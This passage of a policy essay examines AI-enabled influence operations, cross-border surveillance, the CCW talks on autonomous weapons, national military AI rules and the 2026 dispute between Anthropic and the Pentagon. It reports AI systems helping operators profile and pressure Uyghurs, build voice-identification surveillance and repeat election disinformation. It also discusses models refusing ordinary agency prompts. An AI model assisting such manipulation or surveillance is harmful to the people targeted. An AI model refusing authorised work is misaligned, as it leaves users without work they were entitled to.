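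Chatbots may give propagandists the audience they lack, because people already ask chatbots questions. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would ignore a claim from an anonymous account might well believe it from a chatbot.

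### Is AI deception worse, or only cheaper?

A lie is equally dishonest whether a model or a clerk writes it. So far, AI seems mainly to have made influence operations cheaper. The evidence reviewed in *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) showed that campaigns had become faster and larger, whereas researchers had expected AI to make them more sophisticated.

Making influence operations cheaper can still make the wrong they do more serious. A thousand invented people can mislead readers about what their neighbours think, as well as about the facts a single liar could misrepresent. Low prices also attract new customers. The French agency's network supported different political sides depending on who was paying. A propaganda office with fewer employees also has fewer people who might refuse to take part or tell a journalist. Models do sometimes refuse. Claude would not name real people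 as militants for the Russian operator in the Central African Republic, who attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.

A ban on *AI* deception would still miss much of the problem. The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian food scientist. In Peru, Dark Clark's operators posed as education officials and emailed schools with instructions to hold events about Ukraine, then used the events as anti-Ukrainian propaganda (Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). They could have written those emails without AI. States should forbid forged evidence, invented people and hidden government authorship, whatever tools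 produce them.

### Do foreigners have the same claim to privacy?

Many states protect their own citizens from surveillance more strictly than they protect foreigners. The usual justification is that a government has more power over its citizens. It can arrest them, and they may stop criticising it if they think it reads their messages. A baker in Lyon has little to fear from Brazilian intelligence. But privacy is a human right, and the baker cannot vote Brazil's government out. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that German intelligence must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, while the United States has long held that its main treaty obligations on civil rights do not apply outside its borders.

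Distance protects people from a foreign government only if that government has no hold over them. A China-linked operation searched more than 100 WhatsApp groups for Uyghurs in Syria who might inform on armed Uyghur factions, according to RedState's *Iran, China and a Yemeni Missile Cell All Tried to Weaponize Claude* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report. Claude then helped an operator approach them in Syrian Arabic and exploit their money troubles and their ties to relatives still in Xinjiang. Iran-linked accounts profiled people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, according to The Indian Express's *How Iran-linked users put Claude AI to work tracking US Navy warships*.

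AI also removes a practical limit on mass surveillance that used to protect everyone. Listening to a million five-minute calls a day would take more than 10,000 analysts, but software can transcribe and search them all. Foreigners have the same claim as citizens against mass collection without suspicion, because the harm doesn't depend on nationality. States can reasonably have more freedom to spy on particular suspects abroad, where they cannot send the police. Plummer's ban on surveillance of civilians outside conflict zones should make an exception for such suspects, since taken literally it would forbid spying on an arms smuggler.

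### Does restraint invite exploitation?

James Carlini, a consultant on communications networks, argues in International Policy Digest that AI ethics will become a liability for the United States if its adversaries ignore them. He compares this to Vietnam, where American forces often fought under stricter rules than their opponents. No agreement would bind every militia and rogue state, so in his view a code of ethics restricts only those who obey it.

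This argument is serious for weapons, where an army may need to match the enemy's speed. It is much weaker for propaganda, because faking a Russian minister's voice does not protect American voters from Russian fakes. The threat of retaliation might deter some campaigns, but a government can also retaliate by exposing the operators or sanctioning their employers. An open society probably loses more from mutual deception than a society whose government already controls the press. Plummer calls restraint a "strategic wager", which is fair because nobody has measured whether it works.

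The Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and a similar centre for the intelligence agencies, on the grounds that they restricted free speech (El Financiero's *Elecciones intermedias en EU* (2026)). The concern about speech is legitimate, but the administration could have addressed it by limiting what these units may do with Americans' posts, without ending the search for foreign operators.

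### When private companies run the system

Many of these operators are private companies. If a government directs their work, it is responsible for it. If it doesn't, it may still have a duty of due diligence, which means taking reasonable care to stop people on its territory from harming other states. Coco and Dias derive this duty from two general rules:

- The *Corfu Channel principle* comes from a 1949 judgment about mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships. A state must not knowingly let people use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. "Knowingly" includes what the state should have known.
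- The *no-harm principle* requires a state to prevent significant harm across its borders. A known risk is enough to trigger it, even if the activity is lawful.

Both rules require a state only to make reasonable efforts given its resources, and a state breaches them only if the harm actually happens. Some lawyers doubt that the no-harm principle applies outside environmental law. Coco and Dias reply that its origins include disputes about hostile propaganda.

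Before Anthropic published its report in September 2026, France could plausibly have said that it knew nothing about the advertising agency's 70 fake news sites. Now that it can't, due diligence would require it to investigate and, if the findings hold up, to use its laws against the agency. But a foreign government would struggle to win a claim for what has already happened, because hardly anyone read the articles. The duty of due diligence is more useful as a reason for France to act now than as a way to get compensation.

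A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a nationwide system that could collect calls and text messages and identify people by voice, RedState reports. On Coco and Dias's reading, a state that hosts an AI developer should require precautions such as impact assessments, testing and continued oversight. These precautions might catch a customer who uses the developer's servers, but they would do little about someone who runs an open model on a laptop. The duty to stop that person falls mainly on the state where they work, which may be their client.

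## Agreements between states on what to prohibit

The duty of due diligence rests on general rules that states accepted long before AI mattered to them. Governments have spent more than a decade trying to agree on specific rules for autonomous weapons, mainly under the CCW. This convention works through protocols, separate agreements that each deal with one kind of weapon. Existing protocols include ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). There is still no protocol on autonomous weapons, but in September 2026 the CCW's group of experts agreed on elements that a future agreement might contain.

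### From an objection to a rule

If a government accepts the dignity argument and wants to ban weapons that seek out and attack people, its lawyers have to make four choices before it can propose a rule.

States first have to define the weapon. If the definition depends on what a drone is for, its manufacturer can call it a surveillance drone with an attack mode. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September that its definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted them, according to a United Nations transcript. He also explained how specific a human's choice of target must be for a weapon to fall outside the definition. A weapon sent against a particular tank formation that staff have identified can fall outside it, but the definition covers a weapon that searches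 for tanks in general and selects which to attack without a human.

Lawyers drafting an agreement choose between banning a weapon and setting conditions on its use. A ban is easier to understand, but a ban on all autonomous weapons would also prohibit the guns that ships use to shoot down missiles automatically.

States also have to decide who must obey. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) puts duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It does not mention companies, so a government would have to bind its drone makers through national law. The choice of verb affects how strict a duty is. On 3 September 2026, the group discussed whether states "must" have internal procedures for dealing with incidents. The United States preferred "need to"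 because it did not think that current law required such procedures. Russia wanted "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must", according to a transcript from the UN (2026). A state that never investigates incidents would break the rule under Panama's wording but not under Russia's.

Finally, someone has to be able to check whether states are complying with an agreement. Under the December draft, states are to investigate their own incidents and are invited to compare how they review new weapons. The draft gives no state the right to inspect another's weapons and doesn't require states to report to each other.

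### Two tiers

Most governments that want new rules would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers is a simple example. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, but they must take feasible precautions against blinding anyone. The protocol defines the banned weapons by their purpose, which would be a weaker test for software because an update can quickly give a surveillance drone a new purpose.

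The first tier of the December draft on autonomous weapons forbids the use of weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) for some other reason. It also forbids attacks on civilians and the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The second tier contains the measures for human judgement and control, such as limits on area and duration.

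Nearly everything in the first tier was already unlawful, including attacking civilians with a drone. The rule about effects is more useful because legality depends on the commander's foresight. A commander who releases a drone over a province for a week cannot defend the decision by pointing out that only soldiers died.

Delegates argued at length about how to phrase these bans. Under the draft of 3 September, using such weapons "is prohibited in all circumstances". Russia proposed that they "must not be used", and called this a matter of style. Norway agreed that the two versions impose more or less the same duty, but wanted to keep "prohibited" because the text was meant to supply the elements of a future agreement. Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru also wanted to keep the word. The next day Türkiye listed the first two bans among the paragraphs that used "must", which suggests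 that Russia's wording prevailed.

The dispute was about substance as well as style. Using "prohibited" in one part and "should" in another shows readers that the text has two tiers. If every paragraph uses some form of "must" or "should", a government can more easily treat all of it as advice on good practice.

### What the September text kept and lost

The group adopted its final text by consensus, officially on 4 September, though the chair had proposed stopping the clock and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The table compares the final text with the December draft, using the chair's statements and Human Rights Watch's account of the final changes.

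| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention | Kept, with an emphasis on capability |
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Use forbidden | Kept |
| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with international law, in particular IHL | Kept, but with the wider body of international law cut back |
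| Making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Dropped on 3 September |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders' staff should give them "due regard" | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | Added in a later draft, then removed |
| Limit to "military objects" | Included | Dropped by July |

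Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening provisions that had wide support. According to another transcript from the UN (2026), the chair said he dropped the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while a softer "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Germany, Ireland, Cuba and several others regretted the removal, and Germany stated for the record that it would raise the subject again in any negotiation.

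The reference to ethics was weak, because an officer could give due regard to ethical considerations and still launch the weapon. But it was the draft's only acknowledgment that an attack might be lawful and still wrong. Without it, the text covers only objections that depend on how a weapon performs, and an autonomous weapon that targeted people would satisfy the text if it reliably obeyed international humanitarian law.

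Losing the paragraph on design and development may have larger practical effects. Brazil called design the most critical phase, since it lays the groundwork for obeying the rules later. A commander cannot add an off switch on the day of the attack if engineers have built a drone that nobody can switch off in flight. Russia thought the paragraph redundant and proposed instead a sentence from 2019, which said that those developing and testing these weapons must consider the risk to civilians. Pakistan answered that if the paragraph was redundant, keeping it would do very little harm. The text that delegates had agreed by the afternoon of 4 September still addressed design to some extent, because it included legal reviews of new weapons. A review can stop an army from buying a bad design, but it comes too late to influence a design that engineers have already finished.

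The four technical terms were the hardest to agree on. At the September meeting, a representative of Nottingham University suggested definitions for them:

- *Traceability* means recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, so that people can reconstruct them.
- *Reliability* is the probability that it functions correctly.
- *Predictability* means that people can anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions.
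- *Explainability* means that people can understand why its inputs led to that behaviour.

(The suggested definition of explainability spoke only of understanding inputs, outputs and behaviour, but the "why" is what separates it from a good log.)

The chair removed explainability from the sub-paragraph on 3 September. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the whole sub-paragraph, and Israel complained that the standard its words set was unclear. Türkiye pointed out that no complex system or human operator is perfectly predictable, but said that adding a word such as "adequately" would be enough. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for perfection. Switzerland asked how an army could comply with IHL if it could not predict what its weapons would do.

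Removing predictability from the text does less damage than it seems to because, according to what the chair told the next CCW meeting, the measures still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. But nothing else in the text replaces traceability. Without a record of what the weapon detected, an investigator can't tell whether a commander sent it to the wrong place or the software chose the wrong target. Before the final cut, Pakistan objected that it failed to see how states could ensure accountability without traceability.

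### A ban on targeting people

The ICRC asked for two rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban, in all circumstances, on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the Ottawa Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

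The second rule would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives *by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. IHL also allows attacks on things that are military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use, such as a civilian bus carrying soldiers. A tank remains a military objective, but the ICRC is concerned that the bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

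| Autonomous weapon | Under the ICRC's two rules |
|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed |
| A drone that searches for tanks | Allowed, with limits on how the army uses it |
| A drone that searches a town for fighters | Banned |
| A drone that attacks pick-up trucks carrying machine guns | Probably outside the limit, since a pick-up is a civilian vehicle that fighters have put to military use |
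| A drone that recognises one enemy general's face | Banned |
| A drone that picks out propane tanks at a filling station | Outside the limit |

These results are close to those of the dignity argument, but stricter about the general. This is sensible, because software that can find one person's face can also find many others. In the Zaporizhzhia case, shown in the last row, the ICRC's limit would make an investigation simpler, because nobody would need to establish how the station was being used that day.

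In this paper, the ICRC gives practical reasons for the ban on targeting people rather than appealing to dignity. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces to want them, although human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary. It adds that armed groups may acquire or copy them.

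A government could reply that some trench lines have no civilians for miles, and that software may learn to recognise soldiers raising their hands to surrender. This weakens the first reason. Better software doesn't weaken the other two, which concern use by police and criminal gangs, because a more accurate weapon is at least as attractive to them. The adopted text's narrower legal scope makes the police problem worse, because international humanitarian law doesn't govern ordinary policing.

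In November the ICRC was still asking states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target humans. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban these too, as well as autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the CCW's preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the form of control, according to the UN transcript. It also said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, much as Arkin does. The United States has long argued that IHL already provides the framework for judging these weapons. In the September debate, it said measures on testing, bias and training should serve to ensure compliance with IHL.

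Austria answered that states need legal clarity, because otherwise a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. For example, IHL requires feasible precautions, but it does not specify whether a drone may search for an hour or a week. One state's lawyers could approve a week and another's could call the same attack indiscriminate, while both claimed to be following existing law.

An American objection also helps Austria's case. The United States opposed a sentence saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used", arguing that the CCW's own protocols set different rules for mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. General IHL already covered those weapons, but states still wrote special rules for them, partly because a mine can go off long after the person who laid it has left, when the general rules are hard to apply. A drone that chooses its target an hour after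 launch raises a similar problem.

Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots also argued for acting soon. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty wanted rules in place before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The argument is plausible, since an army that has built its training around a weapon will resist a ban more strongly. It also supports a narrow ban, which states can finish negotiating sooner.

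Türkiye joined the consensus in September but recorded reservations about almost all the constraints that other governments hoped to build on the text. It denied that the wording on human control sets a new standard, and said that every "must" in the text reflects only the obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to the first Additional Protocol, so it wants to review new weapons only as far as its own obligations require. It does not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding agreement, and it said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data.

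### Majorities in New York and a veto in Geneva

In the UN General Assembly, where states decide by vote, supporters of new rules win by large margins. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, and eight states abstained, including China, Israel and Türkiye (UN, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Russia complained that the text undermined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The next resolution passed by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), and the one after that by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). When the full Assembly voted in December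 2025, 164 states were in favour, 6 were against and 7 abstained (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

In October 2026, 163 states supported the First Committee's latest resolution. Support has barely changed since 2023, but the resolutions now go further. The first requested a report and the views of governments, the second arranged talks in New York, and the third called on the CCW group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, but voting for negotiations commits a state to very little.

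The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus. By September, 70 of its 128 parties supported starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed doing so at the Review Conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 November to early on the 21st. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the states settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* uses the translation "develop" and cites a Swiss broadcaster as reporting that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

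Experts will now work on the instrument for two years and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. The new mandate is for an instrument rather than just its elements, but any state that was able to block the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also block a recommendation in 2028 that the instrument be binding.

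### Promises outside the CCW

The CCW talks leave out targeting software whose recommendations a person approves. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, cover military AI as a whole. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments attending signed a non-binding declaration. The United States and China did not sign it. The declaration affirms that people remain responsible for AI-enabled weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training.

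The declaration is therefore broad but requires little of its signatories. The testing and training it supports could have helped with cursory reviews like those officers described in Gaza, but each signatory can decide for itself how much testing is enough. In December 2025 the General Assembly also passed a resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations, the resolution arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, and the United States and Russia were among the five that voted against it.

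The Global Call for AI Red Lines covers more than military uses of AI. More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, launched it at the UN in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI are never acceptable, and to set up strong means of enforcement. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission.

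The signatories left the choice of red lines to governments, which made it easier for so many people to sign and spared them the choices that divided the CCW group. People can all oppose "mass surveillance" without agreeing on whether it includes recording the phone numbers that foreigners call. In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, no general agreement on red lines appeared close.

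### Checking software

Even a well-written ban might fail because nobody can tell who is obeying it. Suppose that inspectors may examine 100 of a state's 5,000 drones, and that 50 of the 5,000 carry forbidden software that selects people as targets. If the inspectors choose at random and recognise the software whenever they see it, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

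This inspection would work well for missiles or tanks, but an engineer can delete a drone's software before the inspectors arrive and copy it back after they leave. Few armies would let a rival read their source code anyway, as Türkiye's reservation shows.

Inspectors can learn more from weapons recovered after use, as Ukrainian experts did from captured Russian drones. This favours the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people over a general demand for adequate human control. An investigator who finds "person" in the target profile of a drone without a radio link has nearly proved a breach, whereas two governments could argue for years about whether control was adequate. However, a state that intended to cheat would encrypt the drone's memory and might fit a dummy antenna.

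The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and no army is known to have blinded its enemies systematically since 1995. But violations of that ban are easier to detect than violations of a ban on autonomous weapons would be. Burned retinas are hard to hide, so doctors would quickly notice if an army used blinding lasers, whereas a crater looks the same whether a soldier or a program chose the target.

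### Cheating and reciprocity

Armies also had other ways to do what blinding lasers did, so giving them up cost little. Suppose that breaking a ban is worth $G$ to a state if nobody finds out, and costs it $L$ if its rival finds out and starts using the weapon too. If $p$ is the chance of discovery, cheating pays when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a state would lose 20 by being caught cheating and gain 1 by cheating undetected, a 5% chance of discovery is enough to deter it. If the gain is also 20, the chance has to be at least 50%. States can therefore maintain a ban on a weapon of little use without much inspection, but a ban on a very useful weapon requires better evidence of compliance.

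Autonomous weapons are useful, especially where the enemy jams radio links. How much an army would gain by breaking a ban on them depends on what the ban still allows. A ban on weapons that choose people as targets could still allow the Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on a target their operator has picked. An army would then be tempted to cheat only in attacks where nobody could pick a target beforehand, which are also the attacks most likely to kill the wrong people.

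The formula also assumes that a rival would respond in kind. Legally, a state may not attack civilians because its enemy does, and a humanitarian treaty normally still binds a state whose enemy breaks it. But governments under threat do leave treaties, as some have left the mine ban.

### Going round the veto

In 1996 the CCW's members tightened the rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, where no state could veto it. They finished within a year, and 122 states signed the Ottawa Treaty in December 1997. Its members must report their stockpiles and destroy them within four years, and they have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

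Governments have been less willing to keep to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines when they expect a war with a country outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they fear Russia. A departing member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, the treaty binds it until the war ends. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for that. A ban on software would be easier to abandon than a ban on mines, because a state can restore a deleted program faster than it can replace destroyed mines.

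Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could copy the Canadian approach. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus, and the Los Angeles Times noted that any agreement under the CCW is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. This objection is partly self-serving, but it has some merit, because a treaty without Russia, the United States or China would leave out many of the armies most likely to use the weapons. The September text is weak, but all three countries have consented to it.

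Governments that want a ban can pursue both routes. They can spend the next two years improving the CCW text while drafting a separate treaty on weapons that target people, then open that treaty for signature if the CCW fails again in 2028. Such a treaty would have its greatest effect through trade, because members could forbid their companies to make or export these weapons. The CCW's chair dropped this kind of rule on 3 September. Controlling the parts would be much harder, as the Nvidia minicomputers in the Russian drones show.

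## Limits that governments and companies set for themselves

Governments can restrict how their armed forces use AI, and companies can restrict how their customers use it, without a treaty. These rules are quick to make because no other state has to agree, but whoever made them can drop them just as quickly. In 2026 the US government and an AI company disagreed over which of them should set the limits, and the dispute reached two US courts.

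### What Washington and London require of themselves

The best-known national rule is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive, which is the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that choose their own targets, though people often mistake it for a ban on them. Three senior officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree again before forces use the weapon. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request input from a person. If machine learning changes how it operates, it must be tested again.

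The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target. It leaves out mines, cyber weapons and anything that isn't a weapon system, such as software that recommends targets to people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. A drone that finds and attacks people in a town could therefore be approved if the reviewers believed commanders could use it lawfully and with appropriate judgement.

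The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons was still in force in spring 2026. The Pentagon must now tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, notify it of waivers, and report each year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These duties don't let Congress block a weapon, but a member who learns of a waiver can ask why the need was urgent.

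A second American document has a real list of red lines. In October 2024 President Joe Biden's administration published a framework for AI in national security, which forbade agencies to use AI to:

- track or target people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, or unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability;
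- infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or infer traits such as religion or politics from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff overseeing the estimate;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader;
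- remove the human from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The list of bans does not include autonomous weapons. Several of the bans apply only to acts done "unlawfully", so they add nothing to existing law. Those covering casualty estimates and asylum go further because they specify a decision and what a person has to do.

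The framework's current standing is doubtful. In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that led to it and told officials to review the policies made under that order. Because an administration wrote these red lines without a vote in Congress, the next one can also remove them without a vote.

Britain's defence ministry adopted a policy in 2022 that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy rules out weapons with no human involvement, but the ministry accepts that a person can be involved by setting the weapon's limits beforehand. So although the policy sounds stricter than the American rule, a drone that finds and attacks tanks in one valley for an hour would probably satisfy both governments.

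### What Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for defence users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon did with the model.

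In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing such uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model could resolve that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued partly that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but also that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model would make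 the second problem worse.

The two limits were also narrower than they may sound. The first protected only Americans. The second still allowed an officer to approve targets that Claude had ranked, and Claude reportedly ranked targets in Iran.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The Pentagon would thus be treating Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that military decisions belong to the department, not to private companies, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

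On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on them. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. But on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

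### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the appeals court in Washington. It won in California and lost in Washington.

On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to an adversary who might sabotage a system. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

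On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the second statute by two to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions and saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It judged the company's actions rather than its motives, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treats a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

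This ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges disagreed partly over where the limits are. Lin had evidence, which the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The Washington majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Both can be true, because Anthropic could not switch Claude off during a battle but could deliver a new model that refuses more than the last one. Something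 similar happened by accident in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

Testing before delivery would find many such refusals, though probably not all. A buyer has good reason to insist on this testing, and on a written list of what the model will refuse, even if it does not suspect the seller of sabotage.

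### What OpenAI and Google accept

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as the department broke with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The weapons limit applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, the limit may forbid very little. OpenAI also said the model would run only in the cloud, under its own safeguards, which makes it hard to use on a drone that has lost its radio link. OpenAI gave up more in its contract than Anthropic was willing to, but it may have kept more technical control.

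In a leaked memo to his staff, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". His criticism had some merit as applied to the wording about weapons.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Maven project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed this promise, its best-known limit, in February 2025, and its principles now refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights. Under Hegseth's January order, any new contract with either company must include the clause on lawful use. Some employees of both companies filed a brief in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity.

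### May a supplier say no?

Anthropic's first argument is about complicity. If a company believes that a use of its product is seriously wrong, it may decline to take part, just as a printer may decline to print a leaflet. The company has to accept losing the sale. Anthropic did, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The second argument is that a developer knows its system's faults. A parachute maker can set a limit of 120 kilograms without trying to run the air force, but the air force can test the parachute at 130 kilograms and may find that it works. The Pentagon also knows far more than Anthropic about the conditions in which it would use Claude. So this argument supports a duty to warn the customer and share test results. If the customer's own tests in realistic conditions show that the system is reliable, only the argument about complicity still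 supports a refusal.

The opposing argument is that elected governments should decide how a state defends itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. This concern is greater when few companies can build the best models. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. If one chief executive's refusal could leave an army without a capability it needs, voters would have lost some of their say over defence to someone they cannot remove.

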